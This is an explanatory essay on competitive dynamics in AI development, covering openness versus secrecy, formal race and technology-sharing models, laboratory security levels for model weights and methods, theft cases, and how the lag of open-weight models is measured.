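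The early history of the atomic bomb is a more convincing example of the effect of decisiveness. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and scientists in several countries were still publishing on fission. By 1942 the estimates had narrowed enough for the Americans to forecast how long a bomb would take, and spending rose to 0.4 per cent of US national income by 1944. The Americans went ahead with the first test even though some of the project's physicists still worried about an earlier calculation that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere.

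Emery and colleagues suggested that if larger training runs lead predictably to transformative AI, small differences between leading teams may be decisive, and it would be safer for the teams to conceal their performance. They considered disclosure safer in a more open race, where nobody knows which ideas are needed. The published article warned against hype about language models and cited experts who thought transformative AI was decades away. AI has since advanced much faster than those experts expected, which weakens that reason for treating the race as open.

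### Openness about science, code, data and goals

These two models vary what rivals know about each other's strength, but not the strength itself. In a paper published in a journal in 2017, Bostrom considered the kinds of sharing that change that strength. He mostly used "openness" to mean releasing source code promptly and publishing freely about algorithms and scientific ideas. A developer can also be open about its data, safety techniques, capabilities or goals, and Bostrom argued that these kinds of openness have different consequences.

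Bostrom thought openness was mostly good in the near term. Any number of people can use the same algorithm without leaving less for others, so releasing existing code spreads current techniques at little cost. This had only a small effect at the time because so much was already public. He thought the economic benefits of faster progress would probably outweigh the harm to some workers, though code for autonomous weapons would be an obvious exception.

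Over a period long enough for new research, the effects of openness depend on whether developers choose it or are forced into it. A rule that required every company to publish could reduce investment, because companies would lose the profits from having an idea to themselves. It would also spare them duplicated work and patent disputes. Companies would still have some reasons to do research, since they need people who can understand the latest work, they may own assets that a new idea makes more valuable, and the best young researchers want employers that let them publish.

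A single laboratory that chooses to be open avoids most of the problem with investment, so its openness is more likely to speed up progress. The effect is still uncertain, and Bostrom cites an economic model in which donated research sometimes displaces more commercial innovation than it adds.

The long-term analysis starts from two problems that very advanced AI would create: getting the system to do what its designers intend, and getting the people who control it to use it for the common good. Faster progress leaves less time to solve both, and safety research may not keep up. Safety researchers would probably publish most of their work anyway, so a general move towards openness helps them less than it helps everyone else. But Bostrom expects a modest increase in openness to speed up progress only modestly.

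The effect on how close the race is matters more. If everyone has the same algorithms, competitors differ mainly in compute and data. In a tight race, the leader loses the option of pausing or of using any precaution that weakens the system. If a safe AI runs a hundred times slower than an unsafe one, a developer can use the safe one only with a large lead. By this reasoning, sharing data tightens the race just as sharing code and science does, because it removes one of the few remaining differences between competitors.

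Openness makes it less likely that a small group will monopolise the benefits of AI, and preventing such a monopoly was one of the stated reasons for founding OpenAI. Who gains influence under openness depends on what limits progress. If the limit is compute, power goes to those who can already pay for computing resources, such as governments and rich companies. If only one idea is missing, a small group could add it to everyone else's published work and win the race.

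Bostrom points out that if developers all build on the same published designs, their systems may all have the same flaw. That could undermine some people's hope that many competing AIs would keep each other in check.

Bostrom concludes that openness about safety techniques and goals is plausibly good for present and future generations, because outsiders can help with the safety work and see what a developer is planning. Openness about code and science, however, could make the race closer at the worst time. Bostrom says only that openness about capabilities would "possibly" do the same, and this caution seems justified because the two formal models give conflicting results on this point.

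### When helping a follower reduces the risk

Helping a follower catch up does not always make a race more dangerous. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models two states that learn more about a technology over time. In each period, a state can wait to learn more, deploy a safe but weaker version, or deploy a more powerful version that it understands less well.

If enmity is moderate, or the follower is very far behind, the follower uses the risky technology only if it catches up, so helping it catch up adds to the danger. A hostile follower that is only some way behind cuts corners because it has no other chance of winning. Stafford and colleagues compare it to a runner who is slightly too far back to win honestly. The risk falls if this follower catches up, since it can then compete without cutting corners. In the 2013 model with public capabilities, by contrast,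 the leader never becomes more careful when the gap shrinks.

American officials' worry about sharing warhead locks with Pakistan also applies in this model. A small improvement in safety can lead a state to deploy something it would otherwise have considered too dangerous, and the total risk may go up. Beyond a certain level of safety, further improvements always reduce the risk. States reach that level sooner when enmity is high, because hostile states need less encouragement to deploy the risky version. A leader that wants to share a safety method therefore has to consider what its rival was already prepared to deploy without it.

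### Technology in exchange for restraint

A leader might also use its technology to persuade the follower to stop. Stafford and Trager, whose case for the nuclear version of this bargain appears above, model it for two states doing AI research. Research costs money, produces discoveries at random, and sometimes causes accidents that hurt both states. Each new discovery at the frontier has a small chance of producing transformative AI, which gives a lasting advantage to the state that gets it first and a lasting loss to the other. Until then, both states also profit from ordinary discoveries. The leader gets the whole benefit of a discovery that only it has, and each state gets half when both have it.

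The bargain works as follows:

1. The follower stops its own research.
2. The leader carries on. Each time it discovers something new, it hands over one older discovery, so the gap stays the same.
3. If the leader reaches transformative AI, it keeps that last discovery and the bargain ends.
4. If the leader fails to share, or the follower resumes research, both go back to competing for good.

The leader loses half of the benefit it was getting from each discovery it hands over. In return, it is certain to reach transformative AI first, and there are fewer accidents because only one side is experimenting. The follower gives up its chance of coming first, but it gets a growing stock of technology that the leader has already tested, without paying for research.

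The leader cannot end the race by paying the follower to stop. After a single payment, the follower can take the money and keep racing. Regular payments fail because the leader's research continues while the follower stands still, so the gap widens until the follower is no longer a threat and the leader stops paying. The follower expects this and will rejoin the race while it still has a chance. The leader expects that too and will stop paying even earlier. The same reasoning applies at each earlier stage, back to the beginning, so the two sides never make the deal.

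Sharing technology avoids this because the gap stays the same, so the follower can still threaten to race and the leader has a reason to keep its promise. Sharing has the greatest advantage over cash payments when ordinary discoveries come quickly but transformative AI is still far off. When discoveries are slow, the follower may take so long to fall hopelessly behind that payments work as well. In some cases payments work where sharing does not.

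Stafford and Trager mention a third option, in which the leader lets the follower use its technology without revealing how it works, for instance by selling access over the internet. They do not model this option, but it seems to have the same weakness as cash. The follower would learn little about building such systems itself, so the leader could eventually cut off access with little fear of a race.

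### Why the gap has to be the right size

A race is easiest to prevent when the follower is far behind if ordinary discoveries are not worth much, because a distant follower then gives up with or without a bargain. If ordinary discoveries are valuable, the follower will keep doing research however far behind it is. A leader with a huge lead may then see no reason to share anything, unless it is very worried about accidents in the follower's laboratories. A follower that is very close may prefer its chance of winning to anything the leader offers.

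In one numerical example, the follower refuses the bargain when it is one discovery behind. Both sides accept when it is two behind, and the leader refuses when it is three or more behind. Stafford and Trager call this the Goldilocks effect.

Higher stakes can make a bargain possible, because they give the leader a reason to share with a dangerous rival. Cutting the cost of losing the race from 4 to 1 in the same example made cooperation impossible at any gap. The follower would now accept the bargain however close it was, but the leader no longer had enough to lose to make sharing worthwhile. A bargain also requires that ordinary discoveries not be too valuable. Otherwise, each side does better by keeping or pursuing them for itself, whatever the gap. This may be the harder condition to meet for AI, because every advance brings immediate commercial benefits.

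The model measures the gap by number of discoveries, which nobody can count in practice. Stafford and Trager suggest the leader could instead hand over all its research up to a certain date, or disclose particular milestones on a schedule.

### What happens when one side can cheat

So far each side can see everything the other does. Stafford and Trager relax this in two separate versions of the model.

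In the first, the follower can do research in secret while still receiving the leader's technology. It cannot make much use of its secret discoveries without revealing the research, and an accident would expose it. Under some parameter values, the follower gains by cheating, so the leader refuses to share. The agreement holds without inspections when transformative AI is probably far off, or when accidents are likely or very damaging, because the expected losses from secret research then outweigh the small chance of winning.

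In the second version, the follower cannot see what the leader has discovered, so the leader hands over one discovery at fixed intervals, whether or not it has made a new one. This too can work if discoveries are fairly frequent and valuable but not extremely so, and if each one is unlikely to lead to transformative AI. However, a leader that goes long enough without a new discovery runs out of discoveries to share. The bargain then collapses because the follower cannot tell whether the leader is cheating or has been unlucky.

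In both versions, only one side lacks information about the other, so neither shows that a bargain could survive if each side could deceive the other. In both, the bargain is easier to sustain when transformative AI is far off. If both sides think the next few discoveries could decide the outcome, the follower has more to gain from cheating and less future help to lose, though a high enough risk of accidents could still deter it.

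Information therefore has a different role here from the one it has in the 2013 model, where teams choose their level of safety once and can only use what they know to outdo each other. In a competition that continues over time, a state that sees its rival break an agreement can respond, and the prospect of that response may keep the rival honest. (Some of the models of 2026 also let rivals see each other slow down.)

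### Whether the help makes a later race worse

Stafford and Trager's bargain relies on the follower being able to rejoin the race, because otherwise it would have no way to make the leader keep its promise. This raises the objection that a follower that has received years of technology will be a stronger competitor if the bargain breaks down. In the basic version, however, the follower gets no closer to the leader than it was at the start, because the leader hands over one old discovery for each new one.

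But the answer depends on the model's assumption that a follower's chance of making a discovery is the same in every period, however much it has learned. In reality, the follower might use the leader's know-how to do research faster, which would shorten its catch-up time even if the gap, counted in discoveries, stayed the same. The model also has only two states, so it leaves out the possibility that the follower passes the technology to a third. And if some of the shared technology is dangerous in itself, the follower could do harm with it without winning the race.

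The evidence on whether civilian nuclear help spreads weapons is mixed. Stafford and Trager cite studies finding that countries that received such help were more likely to seek nuclear weapons and eventually to acquire them. Countries that already wanted weapons may have been keener to ask for help, which would explain part of the pattern. One of these studies also found that joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty made a country less likely to start a weapons programme, and later work found that the offer of help persuaded some countries to join.

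The objection is probably more serious for AI. A nuclear supplier can try to help with power stations while withholding uranium enrichment technology. In Stafford and Trager's model, each AI discovery builds on the one before, so whatever the leader shares brings the follower closer to the technology it has promised not to pursue. They suggest that a real agreement could let the follower work in related areas that do not bring it too close to that technology. Such areas would be difficult to identify because the same general methods serve so many purposes.

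## Laboratories stop publishing, and know-how still leaks, 2019–2024

### From staged release to thin reports

The leading laboratories began to give up openness while Bostrom and others were debating it in theory. In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that wrote unusually fluent text. OpenAI published a paper on how the model worked but withheld the full weights because it feared that people would use them to mass-produce misleading or abusive text. Over the next nine months it released successively larger versions while watching for misuse, and it released the full model in November.

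OpenAI did the reverse with GPT-4 in March 2023. Anyone could pay to use the model, but the company published almost no details of its architecture (the design of the network), data or algorithms, citing both competition and safety. Pilz and colleagues contrast this with the GPT-2 publication, which gave details of all three.

OpenAI's commercial reason for secrecy had become much stronger by 2023. GPT-3 cost about $4.6 million to train in 2020, while GPT-4 reportedly cost up to $100 million. In 2019 OpenAI had no product to protect, so its concern about misuse is fairly easy to believe. By 2023 it would have had reason to hide its methods even if they were harmless, and outsiders cannot tell how much safety concerns influenced its decision.

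Other frontier developers became reluctant to share even basic facts, such as how much compute they had used. Pilz and colleagues concluded that improvements in training efficiency now spread mainly when employees change companies.

### Who benefits when training gets cheaper

In their basic model, Pilz and colleagues assume that every developer gets the same improvements, which was closer to the truth when laboratories published their methods. An invented example shows how their access and performance effects work under that assumption, and what secrecy changes.

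Pilz and colleagues report that the AI computing power a dollar buys doubles roughly every two years. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND, gives an estimate that better algorithms halved the compute language models needed for a given result every eight months between 2012 and 2023. If both trends hold, the cost of training a model to a given level of performance falls by about three quarters each year.

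A capability, X, costs $64 million to train in year 0. The leader spends $64 million on a training run, a smaller company $4 million and a university group $250,000. The last three columns show what each budget buys, measured in year-0 prices.

| Year | Cost of X | Leader | Company | University group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $64m | $64m | $4m | $0.25m |
| 1 | $16m | $256m | $16m | $1m |
| 2 | $4m | $1,024m | $64m | $4m |
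| 3 | $1m | $4,096m | $256m | $16m |
| 4 | $0.25m | $16,384m | $1,024m | $64m |

The access effect is that the company can afford X in year 2 and the university group in year 4. But by year 2 the leader's unchanged budget buys training that would originally have cost over $1 billion. If that is enough for a new capability, Y, the leader gets Y two years before the company. Everyone improves at the same rate, so the lag doesn't change.

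Real leaders also spend more each year. If the leader in this example doubles its budget annually, it reaches Y after 16 months instead of 24, and the company's lag in reaching Y grows from 24 months to 32. Costs rose faster than that between GPT-3 and GPT-4.

If the leader keeps all its algorithms secret, a company that makes no discoveries of its own benefits only from better hardware and needs eight years to reach X. A company whose algorithmic efficiency doubles half as often as the leader's needs a little over three. The value of secrecy therefore depends heavily on how good the follower's own researchers are. A leak can also eliminate that value. If an engineer brought the follower all the leader's methods at the end of year 2, and the follower could use them, X would be within its reach at once.

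Pilz and colleagues conclude from this that the biggest spenders, who usually reach dangerous capabilities first, have some time to prepare defences. For instance, they can use their models to find software flaws before weaker models can exploit them. This works less well in biology, where an attack may be easier than a defence. Some specialised models also need little compute. AlphaFold, DeepMind's protein model, took about a thousandth as much as GPT-3.

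### Leaks, theft and changes of employer

There is less time to prepare if a model's weights leak. In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of its language model LLaMA to researchers who applied for them, and within about a week someone had posted them online for anyone to download. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) counts this as a known case of one of the most capable models of its time leaking irreversibly. It counts a leak that the French company Mistral confirmed in January 2024 as arguably a second.

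Meta had already sent LLaMA's weights to outsiders, so nobody had to break into the company's computers to get them. The leak is therefore consistent with the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert survey led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, which found no confirmed public case of weight theft as of December 2025. Meta chose to release LLaMA's successor openly in July 2023, so the leak brought open access forward by a few months.

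American courts have examined one theft of know-how in detail. Prosecutors said that Linwei Ding, a software engineer who joined Google in 2019, uploaded more than 500 confidential files to a personal account between May 2022 and May 2023, according to Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026). The files described Google's own AI chips and the software that makes thousands of chips work together as a supercomputer. While still at Google, Ding discussed becoming chief technology officer of one Chinese start-up and founded another, Zhisuan. According to prosecutors cited in China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026), he told potential investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology.

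Ding's lawyers argued that the documents were not legally trade secrets (Bloomberg Government's *Google Engineer Disputes AI Secrets in China Espionage Trial* (2026) covers the opening of the trial). In January 2026 a jury convicted him on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage, which requires intending to benefit a foreign government or knowing that the theft would benefit one. In August the judge threw out the espionage counts for lack of evidence of that intent or knowledge, Reuters reported in *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). The ruling described the theft as "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*.

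On 1 September the judge sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison and ordered him to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution (Miller, 2026, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*). By comparison, Klaus Fuchs got 14 years for passing atomic secrets to the Soviet Union. Ding is appealing (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*). In October the State Department imposed sanctions on Ding's company, Zhisuan, and on four entities belonging to MiraclePlus, a Beijing investor in start-ups. The sanctions law covers foreigners who take part in or profit from major thefts of trade secrets, whether or not a government is behind them.

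The case shows that one employee with little skill as a spy could copy confidential files from a large and experienced technology company for about a year. It gives no evidence of a state operation, and prosecutors described plans to rebuild Google's platform in China, not a completed copy.

Researchers can also take know-how to a rival without copying a file, because they remember which experiments failed. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021. In 2023, researchers from Meta and DeepMind, two of whom had worked on LLaMA, founded Mistral in Paris. California, home to most of the leading American laboratories, does not enforce most agreements that stop employees from joining a competitor.

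### Security levels for weights

RAND interviewed about thirty experts from government, the security industry and AI companies to work out how to protect a model's weights. Its report lists 38 kinds of attack, from exploiting software flaws to bribery and armed break-ins, and defines five security levels, each by the kind of attacker it could probably stop.

| Level | Attackers | Examples of protection |
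|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Standard commercial security products |
| SL2 | Professionals making a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights on servers only, never on laptops |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies, the company's own staff | Few people with access, and only through software that makes copying hard |
| SL4 | Leading state-backed groups in their routine operations | Isolated storage, with hardware that limits how fast data can leave |
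| SL5 | The most capable states in their top-priority operations | A network cut off from the outside world, and eight independent layers of security |

RAND concluded in 2024 that no company could yet reach SL5 and that doing so would probably take help from national security agencies. SL5 is hard to reach partly because customers use a model over the internet, so its developer cannot simply keep the weights on offline computers.

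The experts mostly agreed on the two lowest levels and disagreed sharply about the top two. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. Some wanted to limit staff access to a few dozen people at most, and others considered this unnecessary or impractical.

### Why methods are harder to guard than weights

The size of a frontier model's weights helps protect them. If the file takes up two terabytes and the hardware lets only one megabyte per second out of the building, copying it would take 23 days, during which someone might notice. At that rate, a written summary of an important training method could be copied in under a second, and an engineer could also take the method out from memory. Most staff can also work with a model without reading its full weights, but the people improving it have to know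 how it works.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues extended RAND's levels to algorithmic insights, their term for the techniques and design know-how that improve AI systems. An insight exists in code, documents, chat messages and people's memories, so a company has to protect all of them. How valuable an insight is also has little to do with how hard it is to steal. The central idea of the transformer, the network design behind modern language models, is short enough to be given away in a conversation at a party.

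A stolen insight is useful only to a thief with the compute, data and engineers to apply it. Such a thief can use it in every later model, which makes it worth more to them than stolen weights, while a thief without those resources would gain more from the weights. How long the insight stays valuable depends on how soon somebody else finds it, which may take weeks or years.

The main defence is to divide knowledge into compartments so that few people know everything. At the second of the five levels, a company would share sensitive work only with the teams that need it. At the fourth, it would restrict foreign travel, require staff to report relationships, and ban AI coding assistants that run on outside servers. At the fifth, it would also provide living quarters on site, and nobody could work in more than one of the most sensitive compartments. This last restriction is a serious problem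 for researchers, who often make progress by combining ideas from different areas.

### How secure the laboratories are

Most public evidence on laboratory security comes from companies' own commitments. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that some developers promise to protect their model weights against criminal groups and insiders, while others have made no public promise.

Anthropic's policy aims to make the company highly protected against most attackers, including criminals, corporate spies, employees and state programmes that use broad, untargeted methods. This goal corresponds to around SL3. Anthropic expects to need a higher standard against states that target it specifically. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) criticises the company for giving only a vague estimate of the resources it will devote to protection, rather than a measurable threshold.

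Practice may fall short of these goals. In *Security*, an undated talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker says that some developers still keep weights on researchers' laptops, which would fail even SL2. *AI Security Priorities*, a research agenda from July 2026, still lists the top level's goal, protecting weights from the most capable attackers, among the hardest problems in AI security. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* reached a first version in 2026, so companies are only beginning to get detailed requirements.

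Brass-Gershovich and colleagues are more optimistic about the lower levels for insights. They think most frontier developers may already have the basic measures in place and could start on the third level now.

### Aschenbrenner's argument for a lockdown

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known argument for much stricter secrecy in *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays published in June 2024. He expected artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI able to do most human intellectual work, within a few years, and thought the laboratories were protecting the secrets of how to build it about as well as an ordinary start-up would.

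He considered methods the more urgent problem. He estimated that if American laboratories kept their algorithms secret, their advantage over Chinese laboratories could be equivalent to having 10 to 100 times as much compute. He thought American chip controls had perhaps tripled Chinese computing costs, an effect that leaked methods could cancel out.

Weights would become critical later, once a model could do AI research by itself. A government that stole such a model could use it to speed up its own research, even if it had been far behind. Aschenbrenner thought a lead of one or two years would give the United States a reasonable margin to make very powerful systems safe, but that if the lead were only one or two months, both sides would rush and skip precautions.

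He therefore wanted data centres with no outside connections and security like that of a military base, vetted staff working in secure rooms, and government help to run it all. He pointed to trading firms, which keep strategies secret even though an employee could give them away in an hour's conversation.

Aschenbrenner's reasoning about safety resembles that of the 2013 model with public capabilities, in which a leader facing a hostile rival can be only as cautious as its lead allows. But the lead he describes belongs to a country whose companies also compete with one another. A laboratory one month ahead of an American rival cannot use a two-year lead over China unless that rival slows down too. Aschenbrenner recognises a similar problem with security, where no company wants to accept a 10 per cent slowdown alone, although he thinks the country would gain if they all did.

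He defends that slowdown by comparing 90 per cent of full speed with a lead of zero, which assumes that rivals would otherwise steal everything at once. If they would not, the trade-off is less extreme. A laboratory working at 90 per cent speed for two years loses about two and a half months of progress, so the measures are worthwhile if they delay the rival by more than that. The six-month delay that Rethink Priorities guessed for GPT-3 would be enough. But the strictest measures would probably slow research by much more than 10 per cent, and they would delay a rival less if it made most of its own discoveries.

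Others argue that the United States could stay ahead despite leaks by moving faster. Aschenbrenner replies that China may be able to build data centres more quickly, and that a narrow win would still leave no time for safety.

### The forecast and the record

Aschenbrenner predicted that "we will leak key AGI breakthroughs to the CCP" (the Chinese Communist Party) within 12 to 24 months, a period that ended in June 2026.

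No public evidence confirms that it happened through theft. Ding copied his files before the forecast, and prosecutors failed to prove that he meant to help the Chinese government. The Claude Code leak fell within the period but exposed only the software around a model.

However, the kind of breakthrough Aschenbrenner most wanted to protect reached China sooner than he predicted. He hoped to keep Chinese laboratories from getting the methods that came after training larger models on internet text, including new uses of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, which was trained this way to reason at length before answering, and kept the details secret. In January 2025 DeepSeek published a paper on its own reasoning model, R1. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite the concept of a reasoning model as an insight that outsiders can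 easily notice and reverse-engineer. They attribute DeepSeek's results at least partly to algorithmic innovations, including training on the outputs of reasoning models.

The lack of confirmed thefts is weak evidence that none took place. National security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the attacks they know of by well-resourced states never become public, and most advanced intrusions go undiscovered for years. Historians needed about seven decades to identify Oscar Seborer as an atomic spy.

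Aschenbrenner expected American laboratories to be years ahead if they kept their secrets. By 2026, most estimates put China's lag at four to ten months. Steady leaks could explain such a small lag, but so could Chinese researchers discovering most of the same things themselves.

*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes 43 sessions of Intelligence Rising, a role-playing game in which people act as governments and AI companies. Theft of weights or algorithms was among the most common events. This is evidence of what players think states would do, but it doesn't show how often such theft really happens.

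### What secrecy costs

Keeping methods secret can slow the safety research it is meant to make time for. One example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published an early version in 2017, and it became a standard way to make models follow their users' intentions, while also making them far more useful. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that a rival who had obtained it before publication would have had an advantage in every later model. A strict secrecy policy would have kept such a valuable method secret, leaving safety researchers elsewhere without it.

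Outsiders also find it harder to check a laboratory that reveals little. Pilz and colleagues want the largest developers to share information about their models because those developers will usually encounter new dangers first. Dividing work into strict compartments could also weaken checks inside a company, since an employee who sees only one part of a project, as most Manhattan Project scientists did, may not recognise that the whole is dangerous.

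A laboratory can avoid some of these problems by protecting its training methods while publishing test results and giving independent researchers controlled access to its models. This helps less when a safety technique also improves capabilities, as human feedback did.

Secrecy may also lead a government to assume the worst about a rival's laboratories, as the US Air Force did about Soviet missiles. Moving laboratories into guarded sites would show other countries how much the technology matters, much as Truman's announcement of the hydrogen bomb programme did.

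## Competing with open-weight models, 2025–2026

### What DeepSeek gave away

On 20 January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that it described as on par with OpenAI's o1. DeepSeek let anyone download the weights under the MIT licence, which allows people to modify and sell what they download. It also released six smaller models trained on R1's answers and changed its terms to let customers train their own models on R1's outputs. Unlike OpenAI, which had kept o1's training method secret and hidden most of the model's reasoning from customers, DeepSeek described R1's training method in a technical report and let users see the model's reasoning.

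DeepSeek's method was simpler than some researchers had expected. It took a language model it had already trained and gave it mathematics and programming problems whose answers a computer can check. The model made several attempts at each problem, and training made the above-average attempts more likely. DeepSeek gave the first version, R1-Zero, no examples of good reasoning, but its success rate on a difficult American school mathematics competition still rose from about 16 to 71 per cent. DeepSeek then added written examples to make the reasoning easier to read, and further rounds of training.

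The report also described failed approaches, such as rewarding each step of an argument separately. Publishing these failures saved rivals some fruitless experiments.

R1 weakened the belief that secrecy could protect a new method for long. Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn’t Real*, argue that OpenAI gave away the most valuable fact by launching o1. Researchers had long speculated that a model would do better if it could work longer on each question, but they didn't know whether this would work at scale. Once o1 showed that it did, rivals could spend money on a goal they knew was reachable, and DeepSeek reached it in four months. However, DeepSeek had a head start, because it had published the reinforcement learning technique behind R1 in February 2024, seven months before o1 appeared.

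R1 also cast doubt on the idea that chips alone would keep American companies ahead. The American law professors Arbel and Tokson think that the American lead before o1 rested largely on computing power, data and money, and that o1 shifted the competition to algorithms, where Chinese laboratories could innovate. *Open-weight models*, a list of findings by the research group Epoch AI, includes an analysis from that month in which R1 rivalled o1 at a thirtieth of the cost.

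The American lead shrank but did not disappear. A month before R1 came out, OpenAI announced o3, a stronger reasoning model. Epoch AI scores o3 at 147 on its index of overall capability and DeepSeek's May 2025 update of R1 at 142.

### The open-weight releases after R1

Before R1, Meta was usually the leading open-weight developer. SemiAnalysis' *Are open models catching up* describes Meta's Llama 2 (2023) as the first open model to approach the frontier. After R1, Chinese companies took the lead. When CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking in November 2025, it noted that a growing number of Chinese companies were working at the open-weight frontier.

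These companies built strong models with limited compute. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, scored 148 on Epoch AI's index, close to the 150 of OpenAI's GPT-5, released the previous August. By Epoch AI's estimates, Kimi K2.5 used about an eleventh of GPT-5's training compute, although Epoch AI calls its figure for GPT-5 speculative. This is the access effect that Pilz and colleagues described, in which a follower can reach an old level of performance with much less compute than the leader used.

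In 2026, DeepSeek released V4 Pro in April, Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June, and Moonshot launched Kimi K3 in July. The French company Mistral released the weights of Large 4 in late October. Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, and Amazon released those of Ergo on 1 December.

Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters (the individual numbers that make up the weights), caused the most alarm in the United States. Analysts suggested that it could narrow the gap with American models within "weeks" (Shen, 2026, *Why China’s open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety*). Government testers, however, placed its hacking skills significantly below those of the newest American models (UK AISI and CAISI, 2026, *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*).

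Few people can run a model of that size themselves. At one byte per parameter, K3's weights would fill 2.8 terabytes, so a user has to own or rent data-centre hardware. Smaller models bring the same capabilities to more people. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched the performance that the best models had reached a year or less before.

### Why a competitor gives a model away

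A company that is months behind gives up less than the leader would by openly releasing a model that was expensive to train. Many customers will pay for the best model available, and once an open model can do a particular task, the price of that task collapses (Interconnects, a newsletter on open models). The second-best model would therefore earn less even if it were kept closed. This probably explains why companies that are behind release their strong models more often than leaders do.

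Free weights attract users, some of whom later pay the developer for hosting or support. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) predicts that open models will gain most in repetitive automated work, where companies care about cost. Competition for these users is severe. According to Interconnects, there are four substantial providers of closed models but many more of open ones, and most users choose only a few. A developer that releases a mediocre model may therefore get very little adoption.

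Outsiders may also improve the model. DeepSeek said in its press release, translated in Geopolitechs' *DeepSeek Launches Next-Generation Model on Par with OpenAI-o1 Official Version*, that it was sharing its training techniques to encourage collaboration. When developers elsewhere write faster software for a model or fix its faults, its maker can use their work in the next version.

Releasing the weights also puts pressure on rivals' prices. Any company with suitable chips can sell access to an open model, so competition pushes the price close to the running cost. In April 2026, CAISI (2026) compared DeepSeek V4 Pro with GPT-5.4 mini, the most competitively priced American model of similar ability. V4 Pro was cheaper on five of seven tests, and its cost ranged from 53 per cent below GPT-5.4 mini's to 41 per cent above it. If customers move ordinary work to cheap models, the leading developers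 have less income to spend on training their next models.

However, open models are not always cheap. Moonshot charged $2 per million input tokens (pieces of words) and $10 per million output tokens for Kimi K3.1 Pro. According to Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, these were the median prices for comparable models, and Kimi used far more tokens than most to finish the same tests.

Some companies profit from the computing power used to run models. Amazon rents it out, so a good free model can bring it business. This resembles Bostrom's argument that a company may fund research it cannot keep to itself if the result makes its other assets more valuable. A Chinese company with too few chips to serve foreign customers may have a related reason to release its model openly, since those customers can then run the model on their own chips.

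Governments want their companies' models to spread to gain influence. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, which Arbel and Tokson quote, the American government predicted that "whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set global AI standards". It also used the plan to direct CAISI to evaluate Chinese models and track how widely people adopt foreign AI, according to NIST, the standards agency that houses CAISI. For a government with this aim, a foreign start-up that builds on another country's model is a small setback, even if the start-up never pays for the model.

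### What developers keep

People use "open" for very different releases. RedMonk (2026), a firm of industry analysts, counts a model as fully open if it has a recognised open-source licence such as MIT, and as open-weight if its terms are more restrictive. By that standard, R1 was fully open. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the best-known definition of open-source software, also expects the training code and detailed information about the training data.

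DeepSeek released neither R1's training data nor all of its training code, but it did publish some of its engineering software in the following weeks. *DeepSeek-R1*, a discussion on the Open Source Initiative's forum, lists software for running models faster on Nvidia chips, moving data between chips and storing training files. Someone who downloads R1 can run and change it, but would have to redo much of the work to rebuild it.

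Developers with several models often release the weights of a weaker one. OpenAI released the weights of gpt-oss-120b on 5 August 2025, two days before it launched the closed GPT-5. Epoch AI scores gpt-oss-120b at 141 and GPT-5 at 150. Alibaba released the weights of a 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 model in July 2025, but customers could use the larger Qwen3-Max, launched that September, only through Alibaba's servers.

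A company can also sell access to a model before releasing its weights. Moonshot was selling access to Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026 and released the weights in November. This made it the only seller for a short period, and it could still benefit from openness afterwards.

The record of how people use its model may be the most valuable thing a developer can keep. According to Interconnects, closed laboratories could pull ahead by training directly on their users' feedback. Developers get much less of this feedback when customers run the models on their own machines.

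### How researchers measure the lag

The simplest way to measure the lag is to compare dates. *How far behind are open models?* did this for 17 tests. On most of them, the researchers set a threshold every five percentage points. They then measured the time between the first closed model passing a threshold and the first open model passing it. OpenAI's o1-preview passed several thresholds on 12 September 2024 and R1 passed the same ones on 20 January 2025, so each of these counted as a lag of 4.3 months.

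The researchers assigned that lag to January 2025, when R1 closed it. This avoids a problem with the most recent data, because a closed model may have passed a threshold last month that no open model will reach for a year, and nobody can include that lag in an average until it ends.

A composite index combines many tests into one score for each model and then matches dates on the score. CAISI does this with a method from educational testing. It treats each model as a student with an ability *θ* and each task as an exam question with a difficulty *δ*. The probability that the model solves the task is

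*p* = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*θ* − *δ*)))

CAISI estimates each model's ability and each task's difficulty by finding the values that best fit all the results. It then converts ability into points. Each additional 200 points triples a model's odds of solving a task. In April 2026 DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. On a task that V4 Pro would solve half the time, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93 per cent of the time. V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which was eight months old, so CAISI reported a lag of eight months.

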